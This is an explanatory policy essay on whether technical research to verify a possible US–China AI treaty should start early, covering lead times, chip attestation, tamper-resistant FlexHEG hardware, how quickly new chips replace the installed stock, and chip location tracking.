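# Should research on verifying AI treaties begin before any treaty exists? The argument from long lead times

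## The argument from lead times, and the terms it uses

In arms control and AI governance, verification means checking, by technical or human means, that a party to an agreement is doing what it promised. No agreement between the United States and China limits how either develops advanced AI, but some researchers want to start building and testing the checks for one now. Their main reason is lead time, which is the time from starting work on a verification method to having it in use widely enough to support an agreement. If that takes years, and governments one day want an agreement within months, research that begins when negotiations start will finish too late.

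### What there is to check

AI companies train and run their largest models on AI chips, specialised processors that they normally install by the thousand in data centres. Most verification proposals involve monitoring these chips because they are physical objects from a narrow supply chain, while code and data take up almost no space.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides verification into checking declared uses of AI chips and checking that no undeclared uses exist. It limits both checks to large-scale work, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months.

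A declared use is one that the operator reports, such as training a particular model on particular data with particular code. The report might be false, or the operator might accurately report something the agreement forbids and hope that nobody notices. So the checker has to establish both that the declared work happened as described and that it obeys the rule. Undeclared use also takes two forms. A known data centre might do work that its operator leaves out of the report, or a state might use chips that it has never reported, in a hidden building or scattered in small groups. A cheat will choose whichever of these four routes is least likely to be discovered, so a system of checks is roughly as good as its weakest part.

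Baker and colleagues then describe six "layers" of verification. Each layer is a family of methods that, if fully built, could cover all four routes by itself. Using several layers together would provide backup if one failed.

| Layer | How it works | State in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip keeps a trustworthy record of its own activity | Needs research; operators may have to replace insecure chips |
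| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips, and analysts compare it with the declared work | Needs research; the strongest versions require redesigned hardware next to the chip |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments show how much computing took place, and trusted machines re-run samples of the declared work | Needs research, sensors and trusted machines |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations safely, perhaps for a reward | Ready; success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
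| Interviews with staff | Inspectors look for inconsistencies | Ready; success depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted signals and cyber operations | In use already; other countries find the results hard to check |

The three layers that rely on people could give some assurance at short notice, but Baker and colleagues judge that a determined state could probably get round the three technical layers until research has made substantial progress. The human layers aren't necessarily stronger, since nobody knows how often they would catch a government that keeps its secret to a small, vetted group. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, any of whom could leak information. The human layers may weaken over time, because fewer people will need to know about a violation as AI takes over more of the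 research.

### The argument

Laid out as premises, the case for starting early runs like this:

1. Rival states will not accept limits on AI that they cannot check.
2. The checks take years to develop, test and install.
3. A political opening for an agreement may come suddenly and close soon.
4. Research is cheap beside the loss from missing such an opening.
5. So research should start now, before any treaty exists.

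The claim about rivals has the widest support. A state that holds back while its competitor secretly continues falls behind and may be no safer. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, describes the condition for restraint as confidence that the other side is also constrained, which does not require liking or trusting it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, derives a formal version of this condition from a model of two countries that might pause frontier AI. They can sustain the pause if each country gains at least as much from it as the cost of monitoring the other closely enough to deter cheating.

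States have sometimes managed without cooperative checks because they could see enough by themselves. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford's Martin School, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) cite the naval agreements of the early twentieth century, since no country could hide a fleet under construction. They don't think computing is like that, because satellite images can reveal a data centre but not what its chips are doing. Even where checks are necessary for a treaty, they are not sufficient. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint where there is none. A country that expects a lead in AI to become permanent has little reason to sign a treaty, however good the verification.

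Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as examples of sudden openings, because each brought fast cooperation between governments that had not been planning it. They suggest that an AI-enabled terrorist attack, or a near miss, could have the same effect. The diplomacy of 2026 is a milder example. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the May summit in Beijing between Presidents Trump and Xi led to a government-to-government discussion of AI safety. By September, according to Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), worries about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two leaders' next meeting. These examples are decent evidence that openings can come suddenly. They are weaker evidence of how quickly openings close, but the argument requires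 only that they may close quickly.

The field is tiny, and its research costs are small for a government. IFP, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reported in August 2026 that by optimistic measures barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification. By its figures, one top-end AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million, and an ideal cluster for building prototypes perhaps tens of millions. These costs cover only research, and fitting equipment to every large data centre in two countries would cost much more. The premise that research is cheap therefore supports designing and testing the checks early, but doesn't, without more argument, support installing them early.

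### How long the checks would take

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the most specific estimates. An appendix covers which mechanisms governments could put in place quickly if they badly wanted to, and which need work well in advance. One candidate for early work is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, a secure processor that sits with an AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure and checks or limits what the chip does. Another is the inference-only chip, which could run a finished model but would be useless for training a new one. A third is the mutually trusted data centre, a facility that both sides accept as secure enough to process their secret code and data.

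| What has to be ready | Lead time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Secure processor and enclosure added to existing chips or servers | 1–3 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| New chips with stronger built-in security | 2–5 years, including the time for them to fill the stock of chips in use | Scher and Thiergart |
| Inference-only chips | At least 2 years, likely more, plus mass production | Scher and Thiergart |
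| Mutually trusted data centre | No figure; possibly "years of collaboration" | Scher and Thiergart |
| Devices outside the chip, such as those in networking equipment | Perhaps as little as several months of focused effort | Harack and colleagues |
| Checks on rules for AI development and use in data centres, taken as a whole | "Within a few years", if serious efforts are made | Harack and colleagues |

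The rows do not all measure the same thing. The figure for new chips includes the wait until they make up most of the chips in use, while the figure for inference-only chips excludes mass production. The "several months" for devices outside the chip is a best case, and Harack and colleagues add that much remains unknown about the difficulty, cost and time of deploying such a scheme at scale. They also rate whether rules on data-centre computing are verifiable as "No" if implemented today and "Yes" after five years of serious effort, which is a looser claim than "within a few years" and perhaps a better reflection of the uncertainty.

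All of these numbers are expert judgements. Nobody has yet taken an AI verification system from design to general use, so there is no record to extrapolate from. The two sets of estimates are not independent either, because Scher also contributed to the Oxford report. They agree on the order of magnitude, which is years for anything that needs new chips and possibly less for add-ons. I would not rely on them for more than that.

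The estimates also depend on how much effort goes in, and so far there has been little. By Scher and Thiergart's estimate, a well-funded programme begun when they wrote, in November 2024, would have developed a secure processor to add to existing chips by some point between late 2025 and late 2027. In August 2026 IFP wrote that most promising verification technologies had still not become working prototypes. Work on devices outside the chip has advanced furthest. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps on every information-carrying wire between a data centre and the outside world. The taps compute hashes, short digital fingerprints that commit the operator to the data without revealing it, and an auditor can later demand the data behind any fingerprint. The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot on one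 rack of Nvidia chips. It combines network taps with recomputation, the re-running of declared work to see whether the results match.

### Research, trust and installation

A single figure for lead time hides three kinds of delay, and an early start does not help equally with each. Call them *R*, *C* and *D*:

- *R* is research: designing a method, building it, attacking it and repairing it.
- *C* is the time it takes to win both sides' confidence that the method catches what it should and steals nothing.
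- *D* is deployment: manufacturing the equipment and installing it in enough data centres to matter.

Let *W* be the political window, the time between governments becoming willing to make an agreement and that willingness running out. If the three stages follow one another, preparation matters when

*R* + *C* + *D* > *W*.

If the sum is smaller than *W*, governments can wait until they want a treaty and still have the checks in time.

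An example with invented numbers, in months, shows what a head start buys. Suppose the window is 24 months.

| Invented case | *R* | *C* | *D* | Total | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No work before the window opens | 30 | 12 | 15 | 57 | No |
| One side's researchers have worked alone; 3 months of adaptation remain | 3 | 12 | 15 | 30 | No |
| Researchers from both sides have tested the method together | 3 | 5 | 15 | 23 | Yes |
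| The same joint work, but the method needs new chips | 3 | 5 | 36 | 44 | No |

Early research took 27 months off the total in the second case and still missed the window. Even with *R* at zero, trust and installation would have needed 27 months. When early work shortens research and nothing else, it can rescue an agreement only if

*C* + *D* ≤ *W* < *R* + *C* + *D*.

The head start is unnecessary if the window is longer than this, and useless if it is shorter. People who make the argument from lead times tend to stress the right-hand side of the condition, though the left-hand side is just as important.

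Early work shortens *C* only sometimes, because a verification device puts one party's electronics inside another's most sensitive building, and the host may not trust them. Scher and Thiergart note that any company along the chip supply chain could have introduced a hidden weakness, and that there is little precedent for a high-performance processor that rival states both trust. Harack and colleagues add that once a factory has made a leading-edge chip, nobody can verify its whole structure without destroying it. Beijing would have reason to suspect a design that American engineers had perfected in private. Daley therefore wants joint testing to begin before treaty positions harden, if necessary through parallel national or unofficial exercises. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) also discusses how to make the research itself trusted by both sides. Another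 approach is to reduce how much needs to be trusted. Under the tap scheme of Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, for example, neither side has to rely on a processor that both have approved.

Early work rarely shortens *D*, because somebody has to make and install the devices, and few operators have a reason to pay for them before there is an agreement. Baker and colleagues think that checks with small margins of error might need a sensor or tap for every data-centre AI chip, which means millions of devices. One exception is confidential computing, a feature some leading chips already have, which lets two parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the result. Manufacturers added it for commercial customers, and a treaty could use it if it proved secure enough against states. Design choices can also shorten *D*. Because lead times for AI hardware run to years, Cankaya's *A System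 Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* requires a system that operators can add to existing machines in "weeks or months, not years", using parts with existing supply chains. The paper sets this as a target and does not report achieving it. If engineers do achieve it, *D* will be shorter because of the method they chose to research, not because they began early.

The sum simplifies the timeline in at least two ways. Stages can overlap, since factories can tool up while testing continues. An agreement could also begin before the checks are perfect, using inspectors and whistleblowers at first and adding instruments later. Both points make the edge of the window less exact, but they don't remove it.

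### When research pays although a treaty is unlikely

Many people think a serious US–China agreement on AI improbable. That alone doesn't defeat the argument, because one can insure against improbable things. A rough test needs five quantities. Let *p* be the chance that a political opening occurs while the research is still useful, *q* the amount by which the research raises the chance that the opening ends in a working agreement, and *V* the value of that agreement. Let *B* be whatever the research is worth without any treaty, and *K* its cost. Research pays when

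*p* × *q* × *V* + *B* > *K*.

To use invented numbers again, suppose a programme costs $200 million, the chance of an opening is 5 per cent, the research improves the odds of success by 10 percentage points, and there are no side benefits. The product of *p* and *q* is 0.005, so the research is worth funding if the agreement is worth more than $40 billion, which is a low threshold for something meant to prevent a catastrophe. If the chance of an opening is only 1 per cent, the threshold rises to $200 billion, and most people who worry about AI catastrophes would still fund the research.

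The test is much harder to pass on *q*, because ordinary circumstances could make *q* almost zero. Finished research changes no outcome if building trust and installing the system would alone take longer than the window, if the research produces a way to verify a rule that nobody adopts, or if inspectors would have been enough. If *q* is a tenth of a percentage point, the agreement in the example has to be worth $4 trillion, and if *q* is zero, no value is large enough. So the usual dispute, over whether a treaty is likely, seems to me to be about the less important number.

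The side benefits count in favour of starting. Scher and Thiergart observe that many of the mechanisms would also serve domestic regulation. Baker and colleagues suggest that a way to check how exported chips are used could replace some blanket export bans. IFP suggests that rival companies could use such tools to prove to one another that they keep certain dangerous biological data out of training. Research might also raise *p*. Scher and Thiergart think effective verification could be "a catalyst for international agreements". Cheaper monitoring can also make an agreement last longer. In Gan's model, growth in computing power during a pause steadily shortens the time a country has to respond to cheating, and halving the cost of monitoring makes the agreement last until month 31.8.

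*K* includes not only money but also the time of the field's few dozen specialists, who could be doing other work. Baker and colleagues also warn that verification without restraint could expose secrets, hinder innovation and concentrate power, though most of that harm would come from installing verification systems rather than researching them.

### Three starting points

"Before a treaty" can mean before anyone asks for the research, after someone asks but before talks begin, or during the talks. These situations have quite different odds.

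Starting research before anyone asks for it saves the most research time, but researchers have to guess the rule and usually work without the other side, so *C* stays the same. Once governments are negotiating, researchers at least have a proposed rule to work from and both sides can attend the tests, but the remaining research has to fit inside the window. Between a request and the start of talks, researchers may have both time and direction, though how much direction depends on who is asking. The most helpful request would be a negotiating demand, in which governments that are negotiating, or about to, ask for a way to check a particular rule.

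December 2026 falls somewhere in this middle stretch. In a July letter, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast the most advanced AI develops. Washington and Beijing also have a dialogue. Neither the letter nor the dialogue specifies a rule to be checked, and IFP wants the US government involved in the research partly because it can say which verification targets an international agreement would need. The question is therefore mainly whether to continue the research before negotiators ask for it, rather than whether to begin it without any political interest.

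### Four objections

- Without negotiators who want a particular check, the research stalls or drifts, and Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* itself asks companies and governments for guidance on which claims matter most, since some tools can verify only one.
- Researchers may prepare for the wrong rule, because governments that could cap the computing used in training might instead restrict AI research itself, a different problem for which *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogues 28 possible mechanisms.
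- The research may be unnecessary, because inspectors could do the job at once: *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) presents a draft treaty as technically sufficient "if implemented today", with political will as the missing part.
- The research may come too late, because AI could pass the point that an agreement was meant to guard before anyone has built, trusted and installed the checks.

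## Tamper-resistant hardware that reports how AI chips are used

Scher and Thiergart estimate lead times of one to five years for security hardware in or beside an AI chip, among the longest of any verification method. Whether an early start helps depends on what work has to be done in that time. Chip makers have already done part of it for their commercial customers.

### How a chip shows what it is running

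The basic tool is attestation, in which a device makes a cryptographically signed statement about its identity, its location or the software it is running. Only someone with the device's secret key can produce the signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out how this happens on Nvidia's H100 chip, partly by intercepting messages between the chip and its software, because much of the design is secret. In outline:

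1. During manufacture, the maker burns a secret key into the chip. Each chip has a different key, nobody can change it, and only a security processor inside the chip can read it.
2. When the chip starts up, it goes through secure boot. A small trusted processor starts first and runs further low-level software only if it carries Nvidia's signature.
3. The chip computes measurements of the software it has loaded, which are short digital fingerprints, and puts them in a report. It signs the report with a key that descends from the identity keys in the silicon.
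4. A verifier checks the signature and compares the measurements with a list of expected values. Intel's documentation calls these "golden measurements", and Nvidia keeps the list.

If everything matches, the verifier knows that a genuine chip started with known software. This doesn't prove that the chip's owner complied with a treaty, since approved software can process forbidden data. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes hardware that also signs a record of the code and data the operator loads later. An auditor with the full logs can check them against the signatures. The operator could still do other work with the recording software switched off, so the auditor also has to account for the rest of the chip's time.

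### Why today's version would not hold against a state

Confidential computing combines attestation with encryption. The machine keeps a customer's data and model encrypted wherever the machine's owner could otherwise read them, and the customer checks the attestation before sending any secrets.

How much the protection slows the chips is now fairly well known. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same work with and without the protection on one machine with eight Nvidia B200 chips. Running finished models was about 1 to 3 per cent slower with good settings and 30 to 40 per cent slower with poor ones. Training across all eight chips was 10 to 13 per cent slower, entirely because the traffic between them was encrypted. The paper did not test several machines working together, as the largest training runs require.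 Nvidia has since extended the protection to a full rack of 72 chips with its Vera Rubin NVL72, which according to VentureBeat is the first product to do so.

Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers would normally accept an extra cost of 1 or 2 per cent for verification hardware, 5 per cent if regulations required it, and 20 per cent with high-level support. By that standard, the extra cost is acceptable today for running models, but would need political backing for training them.

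Security is the bigger problem. Confidential computing protects a customer from a cloud company's staff, its other customers and hackers. Gu and colleagues explain that Nvidia's threat model, the list of attacks a product should withstand, includes an attacker who controls the host computer and watches the cable between processor and chip, but leaves out sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's packaging to probe inside. Under a treaty, the suspected cheat would own the building, keep the chips for years and have plenty of spares to practise on.

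In October 2025 university researchers exploited this weakness with a physical attack on server memory that defeated the protections in Intel's and AMD's processors. SecurityWeek reported that the attack also broke attestation on Nvidia's AI chips, which depends on those processors. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no fix because physical attacks are out of scope, and Intel (2025) also kept them out of scope. Excluding physical attacks is defensible for a commercial product, but a treaty would need protection against them.

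Attestation also depends on trusting the manufacturer. Since Nvidia signs the software and keeps the list of expected values, China would have to rely on an American company's assurance that American data centres were complying. Outsiders can't easily check its claims, because most of the relevant components are closed.

### The FlexHEG design

FlexHEG is meant to address both problems. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a 2024 memo, described an early version of the idea. ARIA, a British government research funder, then commissioned a three-part study. Petrie and Aarne wrote the technical part.

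One of the design's two main components is a guarantee processor, which sits between the AI chip and the outside world and checks what goes in and out against an agreed rule. It can then issue a signed certificate that the work complied, without revealing the model or the data. Because it is much simpler than an AI chip, its designers could publish the whole design for both sides to inspect. It also wouldn't need to be very powerful. Nvidia's Blackwell chips have 192 main computing units, and Petrie and Aarne suggest that a guarantee processor able to repeat the work of one unit could spot-check the rest.

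The other component is a secure enclosure around the chip and the guarantee processor. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a version in which an attempt to open the enclosure wipes the secret keys and can also permanently disable the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. A simpler, tamper-evident version only lets an inspector see afterwards that somebody has opened it.

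Petrie and Aarne think tamper-evident enclosures are enough for checking past behaviour. Ansari (2026) argues for the same standard in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, by analogy with international nuclear inspections. It might work because inspectors can detect widespread tampering by examining a random sample. Suppose a cheat opens 1 per cent of the enclosures in a large data centre and inspectors examine 300 at random. If tampering always leaves a visible mark, the chance that they miss it is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. If only half the tampering leaves a mark, they need to examine about 600 for the same chance. Inspectors must be free to choose any enclosure, and the method works much better against large violations, which most proposed AI treaties are about, than against one compromised chip.

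A tamper-evident seal cannot stop a government that decides to break the treaty openly. A promise about future use therefore requires an enclosure that disables the chip when someone tampers with it, and this is harder to build than a seal.

There are several places to put the guarantee processor:

| Location | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| In the AI chip or on its circuit board | Best access to data, and hard to remove | Needs the chip maker, and cannot be added to existing chips |
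| In a replacement network card | Sees traffic between servers directly | Has to read the chip's memory through other components, which could supply false data |
| In a spare slot or the server's management module | Easiest to fit | Off the main data path, so false readings are easier |
| In processors already on the chip, through new firmware | No new parts | Needs the maker's signature, and outsiders would struggle to audit it |

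Petrie and Aarne's development plan puts the guarantee processor in the network card. Operators can already replace this card with another manufacturer's, as Amazon does in its Nvidia racks, and NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists several generations of its own cards that support attestation. One obstacle is that Nvidia's confidential computing, at least in the version Petrie and Aarne examined, blocks other companies' devices from reading the chip's memory. Nvidia would have to change that before a guarantee processor in the network card could work on a chip with confidential computing switched on.

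In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) call it an open question whether add-ons could ever cover every chip that lacks built-in security.

### What fills the years

Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version of FlexHEG in less than two years and then retrofit it. Petrie and Aarne's plan would cost between $10 million and $100 million, with deployment in two to four years if the parts are easy to integrate. Otherwise, deployment would have to wait until chip makers build the mechanism into new products.

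| Step | Available estimate | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the processor, enclosure and checking software | Roughly 40 to 90 person-years | Money and AI, probably by a lot |
| Changing all leading AI chip designs and manufacturing them | 1–4 years | Early cooperation from chip makers; AI helps with design but not with factory time |
| Tamper testing | Included in the 1–3 years for an enclosure | Money for hardware and rival attack teams; AI to some extent |
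| Showing both sides that there is no backdoor | None | Joint work, better scanning tools, or a design that needs less trust |
| Mass production | None for add-ons | Early orders, using parts that factories already make |
| Installation | Weeks to about 3 months for new machines; none for retrofits | Labour and standard fittings |

The total for design is the sum of Petrie and Aarne's separate projects. The largest is an open-source guarantee processor, at 10 to 40 person-years. A language for describing AI work, with the tools to check and translate it, would take another 24 or so person-years. The enclosure would take only 2 to 10, if engineers can adapt existing methods. This programme would occupy all 50 or so of the field's specialists for about one to two years. Funding could bring in chip designers from elsewhere, and most of the projects can run in parallel.

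AI should help most here. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) surveys the use of language models to find security flaws before manufacture, and tries the approach on one module of an open-source AI accelerator. The open problems it describes include invented results and a shortage of reliable tests of progress. Both look like problems that better models and more effort could reduce. However, the same models will also help attackers, so the hardware will need to be more secure.

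Fabrication is less flexible, since even an unlimited budget would not get a wafer through the factory in a week. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of requirements for protecting advanced AI against state attackers, warns buyers that security features have to be in the chip before tapeout, when the designer sends the finished layout to the factory. A feature that misses tapeout has to wait for a later version of the chip. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that a major change at Nvidia takes three years from design to release.

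Engineers can build on existing tamper-resistant devices. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, four devices from IBM and Private Machines held the highest grade under the American government's standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, though someone had broken an older IBM device. But an AI chip gives off far more heat than these devices, and its operators need access to it for repairs. Funders can speed up tamper testing by paying many attack teams to work at once, and IFP proposes a contest in which teams with small clusters sign mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected. Measuring how often an enclosure raises false alarms after a year of heat and maintenance is harder to speed up.

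Nobody has a good estimate of how long the backdoor problem will take to solve. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips. They also suggest buying guarantee processors from three manufacturers and going with the majority when the results differ. Baker and colleagues list a basic step as unsolved: checking that a scan of a finished chip matches the published design. AI might well solve that, but someone would still have to persuade two security services that the scanned chips are representative and that nothing has changed since the scans. This could take longer than writing the software.

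The alternative is a design that needs less trust, such as the network taps of Cankaya and colleagues, which use passive optical splitters and random numbers that the two sides generate together. The designers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The taps do not monitor individual chips, so the scheme gives up detail in exchange for speed.

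How the mechanism would be mass-produced depends heavily on whether it is inside the chip or in a separate device. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC dominates the advanced packaging used in AI chips and that only three companies make the chips' fast memory. AI chips already go through this supply chain, so a mechanism inside them would add little to it. A separate device for every chip would need its own production line, though it could probably do without the scarcest parts.

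Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027. They mention a prototype that takes high-resolution power measurements, but it is far from the full design. The 2027 target now looks unrealistic. Ansari's review of 20 hardware mechanisms, published in April 2026, found that those most useful for a treaty were also the least mature, and it reported no working prototype of a tamper-resistant meter inside the chip.

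Ansari estimates that such a meter would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread. Petrie and Aarne estimate 3.7 to 7.9 years for the whole process. Ansari's figures come from an earlier report that Aarne co-wrote, so the agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it seems.

### How fast new chips dilute the old ones

In both estimates, about half the time or more goes on waiting for new chips to outnumber the old. If the total installed computing power grows by a factor *g* each year, and every new chip carries the mechanism, the share without it after *t* years is

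1 / *g*ᵗ.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, reported in October 2026 that quarterly additions of AI computing capacity had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If *g* is 2.5, the share without the mechanism is 40 per cent after one year, 16 per cent after two and 6 per cent after three.

Epoch's figure describes new capacity, while the formula needs growth in the total. If additions keep growing at a steady rate, the total ends up growing at the same rate, and other estimates suggest that it is already close. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put growth in total capacity at 2.6-fold in a year, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that it tripled in 2025. The result is more sensitive to a slowdown:

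| Growth in installed computing power | Without the mechanism after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold a year | 33% | 11% | 4% |
| 2.5-fold a year | 40% | 16% | 6% |
| 2-fold a year | 50% | 25% | 13% |
| Yearly additions stop growing | 63% | 45% | 36% |

The last row assumes that the total grew 2.5-fold in the year before the mechanism arrived and that annual additions then stay at that year's level. A treaty that limited the production of AI chips might have this effect. The share of older chips, which lack the mechanism, would then fall more slowly, so governments that want such a limit have the most reason to get the mechanism into chips beforehand.

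The formula also assumes that every manufacturer in every country adopts the mechanism on the same day, which is generous, and that nobody retires old chips, which is pessimistic. And it measures shares, when a cheat cares about amounts. Epoch estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, meaning as much computing power as 20 million Nvidia H100 chips. Extending that at 2.5-fold a year shows what happens if the mechanism arrives later:

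| Every new chip carries the mechanism from the start of | Stock without it (H100-equivalents) | Its share falls to 10% in |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 50 million | mid-2029 |
| 2028 | 125 million | mid-2030 |
| 2029 | about 310 million | mid-2031 |
| 2030 | about 780 million | mid-2032 |

Each year of delay postpones the 10 per cent mark by a year and makes the stock that needs retrofitting 2.5 times larger. The number of devices needed grows more slowly because newer chips are more powerful. According to *Data Insights*, the total computing power of Google's AI chips shipped by Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, while the number of chips rose by only about 65 per cent.

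Even the best case leaves fifty million H100-equivalents of old hardware, nearly thirty times what Epoch thinks OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. A treaty would have to retrofit those chips, monitor them in some other way or switch them off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat shutdown as the fallback when nothing else gives enough assurance. Switching off every chip without the mechanism would remove 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power after one year but 6 per cent after three, as new chips dilute the old stock.

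The two and a half years it takes to reach 10 per cent begin when chips ship with the mechanism inside, not when research starts. Chip makers would first need 1 to 4 years to change their designs, so work that starts in December 2026 would reach 10 per cent between mid-2030 and mid-2033. Companies might pay for some of the features without a treaty, because they want to keep rivals and foreign governments from stealing their models. Under the SL5 standard, buyers are already meant to ask chip makers for attestation, encrypted connections and tamper protection. If those features are good enough for a treaty to build on, part of the wait could pass before negotiations begin.

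### Fixing the design too early

Building a mechanism into millions of chips before anyone has agreed on a treaty risks building the wrong one. A recent example from cryptography is HAWK, a candidate for an American standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. It had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reports that in July 2026 an AI model working with one researcher found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys, after 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com.

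Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the damage was small. If a chip maker had built it into fixed circuits for signing attestations, those chips would have carried a weakened signature scheme for as long as they were used. At least one governance proposal is similarly rigid. Ansari describes a design that scatters thousands of tiny security blocks across a chip and keeps their public keys in permanent memory. It checks licences with circuits for ECDSA, a common signature scheme that a large quantum computer could break.

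The example is a stronger argument against early manufacture than against early research. Reviewers found HAWK's flaw because its designers had published the design years before anyone depended on it, and a verification mechanism would also benefit from early publication.

The FlexHEG answer is to make the device updatable. A guarantee processor would accept new rules or new software only if enough of a fixed list of parties had signed the update. This creates problems of its own:

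- Something has to check the signatures on updates. If that part uses a scheme that fails, an attacker can forge an update and replace everything else. Requiring two signatures based on unrelated mathematics would reduce the risk, at the cost of a more complicated device.
- If both governments have to approve every update, either can block the repair of a known flaw. If one can approve updates alone, it can rewrite the rules, and perhaps shut down the other side's data centres.
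- Every update needs a new inspection, since a backdoor could arrive in the update after both sides have approved the original.

Putting the guarantee processor in a replaceable card avoids some of this, because engineers can change the hardware when its cryptography fails. But the card is also easier for a cheater to remove or bypass, so its security depends more on the enclosure and the inspectors. For research that begins before anyone knows what a treaty will require, it still seems better to use the card and reserve permanent circuits for functions that almost any agreement would need, such as a secure identity and secure boot.

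## Tracking where AI chips are

Most proposed limits on AI depend on knowing where the chips are, because a chip that accurately reports its own work is of limited use to a treaty if a rival has ten thousand others that nobody knows about. Even without a treaty, the US government already wants to track chips so that it can stop smugglers from taking American ones to China.

### Registers and physical counts

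A chip register lists who owns each chip and which building it is in. In the version Scher and Thiergart describe, each country would report its data centres and the chips inside them, and inspectors would visit to check that a random sample of those chips is there. If inspectors were concerned that operators might move chips between visits, they could add cameras and watch the exits. Scher and Thiergart rate a register as highly feasible within a year. The difficulty is political, because countries would have to let foreign inspectors into the buildings.

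The register should ideally begin at the factory, because counting chips can reveal that a registered chip has left but not that a chip was never registered. Fewer than 20 facilities were making leading AI chips in 2024, so new chips are fairly easy to record. Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of the millions already sold. American export paperwork doesn't fill the gap because, as *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains, it shows cumulative shipments rather than what a data centre holds today. Only foreign data centres in one special licensing programme have to keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

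Cheats can also fake a count. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme used dummy servers with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for machines already sent to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the data centre's law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check that machines actually run and look for signs that someone has moved the stickers. A government could stage a better deception, though treaty inspectors would presumably also inspect more carefully.

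### Measuring distance by delay

The remote method uses a landmark server, a trusted computer in a known place. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the basic exchange. The server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took. No signal travels faster than light, so the time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

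maximum distance = signal speed × reply time ÷ 2

The round-trip time is halved because the signal has to go out and come back. If a signed reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the question, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds each way. Light travels about 300,000 km a second, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. Light travels at about two-thirds of that speed in ordinary optical fibre, which reduces the limit to about 1,000 km. The larger figure is safer against a state, because radio links and hollow-core fibre carry signals at nearly the full speed of light.

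Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip's owner says the chip is in Malaysia. If the chip replies within 10 milliseconds, it can't be on the Chinese island of Hainan, about 2,000 km from Singapore, or on the mainland beyond it. That may be all the government needs to know for export controls.

Someone trying to cheat can delay a chip's reply but can't make it arrive early, so a fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply might mean a distant chip, a congested network or an indirect cable route. Each extra millisecond, including any time the chip spends computing its signature, adds 150 km to the chip's maximum possible distance from the server. That distance defines a circle around the server, and using several servers can narrow the chip's location to the area where their circles overlap. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports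 that fewer than 500 servers could give good accuracy worldwide.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the best accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles. That is too coarse to show which of two data centres in the same town holds a chip, or whether the chip is in an undeclared warehouse between them.

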